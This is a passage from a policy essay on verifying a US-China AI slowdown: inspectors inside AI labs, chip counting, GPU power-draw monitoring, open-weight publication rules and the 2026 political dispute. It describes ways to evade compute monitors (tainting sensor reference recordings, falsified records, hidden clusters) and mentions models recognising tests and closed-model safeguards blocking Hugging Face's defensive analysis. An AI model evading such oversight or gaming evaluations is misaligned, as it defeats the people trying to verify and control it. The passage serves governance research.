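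The ban could therefore wait until models approached the level at which governments relied on confinement, unless biological and hacking risks required it sooner. Until then, Plan A could allow open releases below the ceiling and offer privacy to people who distrust both governments. But the two governments would have to agree on the threshold before a company reached it.

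## Inspectors inside AI companies, and whether verification needs a closed rival

Plan A relies on monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to get ready. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety argue that governments don't have to wait for it, because human inspectors can do the job. Under their proposal, which they call whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. Their article does not discuss published weights.

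Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are a promising place to start US–China cooperation because anyone can examine them. Their proposal is compatible with putting inspectors inside AI companies, since testing a model and inspecting its developer provide different information.

### What inspectors could check

The inspectors would work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja think this would be simple to set up, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. AI agents could search the records for possible violations.

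The inspectors' main purpose would be to prevent an intelligence explosion. They could start by checking whether the jobs that used the most compute were research on making models more capable. They could limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised and how much compute the company used to run its own models internally. They could also stop AIs from starting training runs by themselves.

Inspectors could enforce limits on post-training too. They would see whether the training data targeted coding or medicine, for example, and could block a model's release if it had improved too much. In data centres meant only to run finished models, they could check that nobody was training new ones.

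*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Scher points out that the US has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Whole-lab inspection is unusual because the inspectors would come from a rival country and could read almost everything.

### Secrets and hidden projects

An inspector who can read a company's code can also learn its methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because researchers already move between companies and publish their work, and governments can steal much of the rest. That is only partly convincing, because a spy gets fragments and risks arrest, whereas an inspector would have legal and nearly complete access. American companies would have more to lose than Moonshot, because they are ahead and because Moonshot's rivals can already download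 its best published models and read much of its research.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this problem can make itself worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the deal in the other country use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

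China has accepted American inspectors in another sensitive field. A 2022 agreement gave US inspectors full access to Chinese companies' audit records, which averted the threat that the companies would be forced off American stock exchanges. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the head of the US audit regulator watched inspections in Shanghai in October. Audit records are much less sensitive than frontier AI research, but the agreement suggests that Beijing will admit inspectors when refusing would have serious consequences.

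The two governments have not come close to this on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

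Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared companies and laboratories. Choussat and Khoja propose getting production and sales records from the main chip suppliers, comparing them with the chips at declared sites, and searching for the rest using satellite images and electricity data. They expect this to produce a confident count, and Plan A's team similarly expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. But the think tank IFP found in an August 2026 report that the United States has done too little to stop chip smuggling, so sales records may not show where the chips are now.

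Even a 1% error would matter. Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be about 200,000. By the same arithmetic as before, those chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about ten weeks or run more than 8,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Some of the relevant chips are in third countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If so, inspectors at Moonshot's offices could read the company's records of the training run, but they would need the Thai data centre's help to confirm that the records were complete.

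### The case for starting with open models

To check a closed model, a foreign government has to trust the developer or arrange special access. Anyone can download an open model and test it against an agreed standard, and experts in another country can repeat the test. Loke and Casper note that the United States and China already test open models. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

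Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical and policy experts. It could draw up shared standards for high-risk open models and later help set limits for closed ones. They warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to hurt the other's companies. But both governments want open models to thrive, and a serious accident could turn the public against such models. In July, both governments signed a statement by 21 Asia-Pacific economies that backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

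Evaluators can test a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. They can fine-tune it to find out what a determined attacker could do with it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Customers of a closed model see only the answers that its developer allows. In *AI 2027*, American officials lack this access to DeepCent-2 at the June 2028 summit.

The main weakness of this approach is that open weights make checking easiest after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Daley writes that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after others have copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Governments could require tests before release, but evaluators would then need the developer to give them the weights, just as they would with a closed model.

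The tests are also imperfect. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Scher adds that models are getting better at recognising tests, so a good result cannot prove that a model is safe.

### What published weights leave out

A published model is weak evidence of how much compute went into training it. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can see that each token uses 104 billion weights, but not how many tokens Moonshot trained it on. The usual rule of thumb gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 10 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁵ for 50 trillion, and the file would be the same size in both cases.

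Training data is also hard to reconstruct from weights, but inspectors can ask to see it. China's police inspected AI companies across the country in 2026 and reported problems with how more than 60% of them sourced, labelled or used training data (Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). Beijing therefore already inspects AI developers in China, though letting Americans inspect them would be a much bigger step.

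Inspectors also can't tell from published weights whether the developer has kept a stronger model for itself. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained gains in capability, since a sudden improvement during a halt could indicate forbidden research. Regular open releases would give both governments plenty of models to test, but a cheating developer could keep the improved model private.

The table compares what each approach could establish.

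| Question | Testing published weights | Inspecting the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Yes, within the limits of the tests | Yes, if inspectors can test it |
| How much compute did training take? | Only a rough guess | Yes, if the records are complete |
| What data and methods did the developer use? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Is there a stronger unreleased model? | No | Probably |
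| What are people using the model for? | No | Only on computers the inspectors can monitor |

### Verification technology in 2026

The technology for checking AI work automatically is still immature. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on it worldwide. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

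One of the better-tested ideas is to measure a chip's electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a small model or trained it. Kimpson fitted a detection program only to permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

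This method does not depend on whether the model's weights are public, and Kimpson's training examples included fine-tuning. But it would be difficult to scale up, because at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have over 11,000 an hour. The per-chip rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. Inspectors could respond only to alarms that occur on many chips at once, which would still catch a large training run but could miss someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few chips.

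An operator could also sabotage the sensor's reference recordings by secretly training a model while inspectors made them. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings made the program miss one type of hidden training completely. During permitted work, the program raised no alarms that would have revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. Kimpson did not test whether an operator could fool the program by adjusting the disguise.

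Another method records the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors store a hash of all this traffic, a short code that changes if the data does. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by amodo, suggests that such tools might check claims such as that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests.

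Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of a data centre's jobs. If a fraction *f* of the jobs break the rules and inspectors check *n* of the data centre's jobs, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, they need to check 300 jobs if 1% break the rules, or about 3,000 if 0.1% do. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a violation and that the operator can't keep any jobs out of the sample.

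Published weights would make it easier for inspectors to verify a job by running it again and comparing the results. They need a secure way to use a closed model's weights, but they could run their own copy of an open model and would only have to protect the users' data.

Even the more automated designs need people on site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes cameras or guards, and inspectors who check that the equipment is properly connected. Cryptographic methods are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that proofs of how a developer trained a model still need research. It also finds no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run before the chips will start it.

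Simpler checks could be ready sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where chips are, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. They think governments could introduce all of these methods in about a year. MIRI describes a low-tech option in which inspectors visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.

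IFP agrees that governments could verify compliance with an international agreement today by intrusive means such as large-scale inspections, but worries that without better technology, "pacing" AI could come to mean pausing it. Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors could already enforce detailed limits. They are probably right about a company that keeps honest records, but a company whose government was helping it cheat could falsify its records, so detailed limits would be much less reliable than a simple ban on large training runs.

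### Checking training at an open developer

A deal to limit the training of new models does not require a closed rival, meaning one that keeps the weights of its strongest models in data centres it controls, though some readers of *AI 2027* may conclude that it does. Moonshot could keep K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face and still let American inspectors watch it train the next model. The inspectors would need access to Moonshot's chips, code and staff, which Moonshot could still grant after publishing its weights.

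A closed developer is no easier to inspect than one that publishes its weights. Either can falsify records, rent chips abroad or hide a project, and outsiders can't test a closed developer's models without permission. Inspectors should therefore care more about whether a company will let them in than about whether it publishes weights.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to limit further training, because other organisations can train the model outside the inspected company, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A ban on strong post-training would have to cover every organisation with the weights and enough chips, whereas inspectors at a closed developer could enforce it in one place.

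### Limits on use

Developers can control what people do with a model much more easily if they keep the weights, as the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of Chinese open models as evidence that developer-controlled safeguards have limits.

Inspectors could still monitor the companies that run open models for others, and large data centres could agree to run only models on an approved list. Scher warns that monitoring what people ask AI to do would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips. Checks become harder outside data centres. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* considers data-centre verification workable with new hardware, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

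A closed Chinese rival would not be enough to limit how AI is used, because people could still download models like Amazon's Ergo. Limits on use require either that every developer of sufficiently capable models keep the weights private, or that governments control nearly all the chips that can run those models.

### Counting developers

Shared weights let many more organisations produce a strong model. Most projects, like the hundreds of Korean models built on Qwen, are too small to affect the frontier, but inspectors can't tell which ones matter by counting them.

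Counting large groups of chips would be more practical. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, at most 2,000 separate sites can have 10,000 each, which an international inspectorate could manage. But the same total could make up 1.25 million clusters of 16, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The more an agreement tries to restrict fine-tuning, the closer the number of clusters to inspect gets to 1.25 million.

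Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that fine-tuning is easier to spread across scattered hardware than training from scratch. To detect distributed training more generally, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes random inspections and visits to suspicious sites, where evidence at one site might expose the whole network. This could work against a large operation, but it would do little to catch a group fine-tuning a model on one small cluster, because that group has no network to expose.

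### When open models can do AI research

The best argument for requiring a closed rival is that open weights would make it harder to limit AI research done by AIs. Choussat and Khoja's most important limit is on this research, and it largely restricts how people use models. Inspectors could enforce it inside Moonshot, but if Moonshot published a model that could do this research, anyone with enough uninspected chips could use it elsewhere. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can replace human researchers.

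Frontier research still needs enormous numbers of chips for experiments and training. Most of those chips are in places inspectors could find, whether or not the companies using them publish weights. Insisting that China close its models first would delay an agreement while developers released stronger models. It would also end the outside testing that Loke and Casper value.

For the open models of December 2026, the argument against requiring closure is stronger. METR estimates that Anthropic, which has far more compute than a secret project could hide, is making AI progress at only about twice its historical rate. A downloaded model would help a small project much less. But an open-weight superhuman AI researcher would change this, and one could appear by mid-2028 if Lifland and colleagues' forecast is right and open models lag closed ones by six months. Inspectors would then have to find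 every cluster large enough to do useful research with it, and a chip count with a 1% error would no longer be good enough.

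## The 2026 dispute over releasing strong weights

If governments stopped the developer of a superhuman AI researcher from publishing its weights, they would not have to track down downloaded copies later. In July 2026 the United States and China were each considering restrictions on Chinese open models. By early December neither was known to have blocked a release, though China had drafted export rules that would let it do so. The American proposals would mostly restrict who could use Chinese models inside the United States, which would do little for a slowdown because the weights would remain available everywhere else.

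### Washington's threats

Four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios reported that Trump administration officials were again looking for ways to steer American companies away from Chinese models. They were considering regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and security warnings instead of an outright ban, according to a summary in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

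The threats soon became more specific. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. But it had listed none over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

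China's commerce ministry replied on July 27 that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already written that he did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI would be one of the victims of any distillation.

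Blacklisting might have achieved less than officials hoped. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the Entity List, but that did not stop Americans from using its models. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face wanted an AI to analyse the attack, but the safeguards on closed American models blocked much of the work, so the company ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that Hugging Face used a compressed version from Nvidia.

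### The open letter and Anthropic's refusal

Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They want Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful distillation through targeted laws. The letter does not mention China.

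The Hugging Face break-in supports their point about defence, at least for hacking. It is weaker evidence about biology, where a defender may need factories and months of work as well as a good model.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total number of signatories at 235. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both opposed open models. Google and OpenAI may have signed partly to avoid bad publicity, since their absence from the first list had quickly become the focus of attention, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Many other signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run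 them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei explained why in a July 27 statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he did not think one would be useful. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than the United States has, which it could do in secret. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would not prevent them, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

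Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

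Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made open models good. David Sacks had made a related charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to shut out competitors. The criticism is partly fair, because mandatory testing protects people only if developers may not release the models that fail, so it could amount to a ban on the strongest models. But Anthropic's own models would face the same tests, and nobody can withdraw open models after a mistake, which is a good reason to be stricter with them.

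Amodei's statement is also more useful than the letter for thinking about a treaty. He wrote that testing "would need to be global", with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement, and thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. His other proposals make that harder, because the people asking Beijing to cooperate on testing would also want to restrict its supply of chips.

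### Pacing and containment

On July 28, more than a thousand employees of AI companies issued a statement seeking tools to pace AI development. Like inspections and chip monitoring, these tools are meant to let developers slow down without simply trusting their competitors. But if they applied only to American companies, Chinese developers could keep publishing stronger models.

China would also have to believe that a slowdown was not aimed at holding it back. Chinese state media already interpret American AI policy as an attempt to do so. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes experts who attributed the July proposals to fears of losing a technological monopoly, and describes a long American effort to contain China, from chips to language models. In September, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Gao and Huang (2026) that the United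 States was in a period of "strategic ambivalence" towards Chinese AI (*How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*).

Those articles are about restrictions on Chinese models, but a proposal for a joint slowdown could be read the same way. It would slow AI development in both countries while the United States was ahead, and the chip controls would make it difficult for China to catch up afterwards. The suspicion would be easier to answer if American companies slowed down first or the US government offered to relax the controls, though either concession would shrink the American lead.

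### What Washington did

In August, the White House finished its framework for new AI models, which lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reported that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it relies on developers wanting to cooperate with the US government.

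As a result, the government reviews models it could switch off later, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but does not restrain models it could never recall. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, warned that the framework could unintentionally help Chinese open models.

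Congress has been more alarmed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. They pointed out that a model is harder to trace because anyone can adapt and rename it. They also described breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

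Even so, none of the report's five headings for recommendations is a ban on Chinese weights. The headings are building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting durable rules with allies. These steps might reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but they would not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of its next model.

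### What Beijing did

China's leaders gave conflicting signals in July. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's best models, including open ones. Later that month, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

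On October 16, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), developers would need a licence to export a large model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a model of its size would need a licence regardless of how much compute its training took.

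Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that open releases would, for now, qualify for automatic licensing, which in most cases means approval as soon as the company files. The controls would not cover technology already public or access through apps and programming interfaces.

Some parts of the draft are stricter. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear how officials would apply these rules to a general model that can do both. A strict reading might forbid the release of K3.1 Pro, which can carry out much of a simulated attack.

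A duty to register exports took effect immediately, while the rest of the draft was open for comment until November 15. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the process, and an account linked to state television said companies could carry on "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, less than three weeks after the announcement.

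The Chinese government has not yet restricted the publication of model weights, but it is building a system that could. If officials ended automatic approval of open releases, they could hold back the strongest models without a new law. Chinese companies could still sell foreigners access to those models, as American closed developers do. The US government has no comparable system for open models, and trying to create one would raise the unresolved question of whether weights are protected speech.

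Neither government has promised the other anything of this kind. In September, the month of the Trump–Xi meeting, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Either government could use the channel to warn the other about a dangerous model, though by then the model might be on thousands of machines. The dialogue at least gives negotiators a place to discuss limits on training and publication.

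### Why companies publish

Publishing weights suits a company that has a good model but too few chips. Moonshot could not keep up with demand for K3, but publishing the weights let people run it on other companies' hardware. Publication also helps Chinese companies win trust abroad. Uren recounts that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that Z.ai had to be open for now if it wanted people to use its models.

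The Chinese government gains influence. According to the House committees, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers withstand heavy losses. Luong says China also benefits at home, because open models need less compute to deploy effectively, which lets Chinese manufacturers use them widely and collect data that improves later models. American chip controls do little to stop this.

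American customers mainly want low prices. According to Slashdot, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and other technology executives have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs. The House committees also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer about their use of Chinese models. A ban would raise these companies' bills and force them to replace systems that already work.

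An American ban would have little effect on customers in other countries. Brookings compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices in the United States while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. Restricting American open models could have a similar effect, since Just Security expects third countries to build on Chinese ones instead. Both arguments are about commercial leadership, but they also apply to safety, because a criminal in a third country could still download K3.1 Pro after a ban.

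These incentives may weaken. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, a sign that developers want to earn more from their models. A company with enough chips to serve its own customers would have less reason to give its best model away. Relaxing American chip controls might therefore reduce open releases, but Chinese companies could also use the extra chips to train stronger models.

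### Three terms for an agreement

The two governments could ban developers from publishing models that test above a set level of capability, require them to wait a fixed time before publishing, or set a shared limit on training and let them publish anything below it. The protection from the first two options would depend on what happens at the frontier.

The table gives estimates, in months of normal progress, of how far the best public model would trail the frontier two years after signing. The estimates assume that open models start six months behind and improve at the frontier's usual speed until they catch up.

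| Rule on publication | Frontier stops | Frontier at half speed | Frontier at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 12-month delay | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Nothing stronger than today's open models | 6 | 18 | 30 |

These figures are for a case in which everyone complies and nobody steals a model. They also leave out what people achieve by fine-tuning models that are already public.

### No publication above a tested capability

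Under a capability limit, evaluators would test each strong model before release, and the developer would have to keep the weights private if the model scored too high. Plan A's ban on new advanced open weights is a version of this, though its threshold is unclear. The tests could focus on dangerous skills such as designing pathogens, hacking or doing AI research. A model like the original K3, which was good at office work but much weaker at hacking, might then pass even though a limit on general ability would have blocked it.

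Chinese open developers would lose the most from the limit because they publish most of the strongest models. It would also affect Amazon if it wanted to publish a successor to Ergo. Third countries would lose free access to better models, while American closed-model companies could keep selling theirs. Beijing would have reason to suspect that the limit was meant to protect those companies, so it would probably want Chinese evaluators to help design the tests and set the passing scores.

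Evaluators would need the weights before publication, and they would have to test both the model as delivered and what a skilled user could turn it into. A limit would need a safety margin, since further training can improve a model as much as it improved K3. Governments could compare hashes to check that a developer had published the same file that passed, but they would also have to prevent theft of the models that failed.

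If a developer in a third country refused to comply, a single release could undo the limit for everyone, since people in China and the United States could download the model too. No such developer appears close to the frontier today, but over time more would be able to reach any fixed threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model just over the limit at signing would take one twenty-seventh as much compute three years later. The signatories could offer reluctant countries access to closed models or withhold chips from them. But once a developer elsewhere had released a model over the limit, the signatories would gain little by forbidding their own developers to release equally capable ones.

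### A fixed delay before publication

With a delay, a developer would finish a model, register it and wait 12 months before posting the weights. It could sell access in the meantime. Chinese companies would lose some of the attention they get from publishing near-frontier models, and those short of chips would struggle to meet demand for access. Third countries would still get the models eventually, so Xi could accept a delay without abandoning his support for open source.

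The two governments would mainly need to verify when the waiting period began. A developer could give both a hash of the finished weights, and they could compare it with the published file a year later. Any further training would change the hash and would have to restart the wait, because otherwise a developer could register an unfinished model and improve it for 12 months before release. China's export registration could be adapted for this, but the United States would need a new procedure.

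A delay avoids arguments about which models are dangerous, but it also means that a model would become public on the scheduled day whether or not anyone had prepared for it. It also works badly with a long pause. If frontier development stopped, open developers six months behind would take six months to catch up and then wait another 12 to publish, so the public would have frontier models after 18 months. That would easily cover the three-month setback in *AI 2027*, but not the decade or more that Plan A adds before superintelligence.

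If only weak developers refused to comply, delaying releases would work better than limiting capability. If the frontier kept moving at normal speed, the best legally published model would be 18 months behind it. A third-country developer that trailed by more than that could publish immediately without making anyone more dangerous, because better weights would already be public. If a developer as good as Moonshot refused, the gap would shrink back to six months.

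### A ceiling on training with free publication below it

A shared ceiling would stop everyone from training models above an agreed level of capability, and developers could publish any model that complied. MIRI's draft treaty is similar, but it caps compute instead of capability. American companies that sell closed models would lose the most. If the ceiling were at today's frontier, Chinese open models could reach it in about six months, and customers would have less reason to pay for closed ones. China and third countries would gain, so this may be the easiest of the three terms for Beijing to accept and the hardest for Washington.

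Governments would have to verify training, by sending inspectors to AI companies and searching for undeclared chips, but they would not have to monitor publication. The ceiling would have to cover further training of existing models, and companies that already had models above it would need to keep them secure.

The difficulty is choosing where to set the ceiling. Any model at the ceiling could end up on a criminal's computer with its safeguards removed, so the ceiling would have to be lower than one for models that stay in guarded data centres. K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may already exceed what governments would consider safe, and a new ceiling could not undo its release.

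A developer in a third country that rejected the ceiling would have to train a stronger model, which takes many more chips than publishing one. Other governments could therefore detect a refusal more easily and would have time to respond. But the developer could start from the best published model and would need only enough compute to improve it. If it then released the stronger model, the ceiling would still limit what American and Chinese companies could train, but anyone could download a model that exceeded it.
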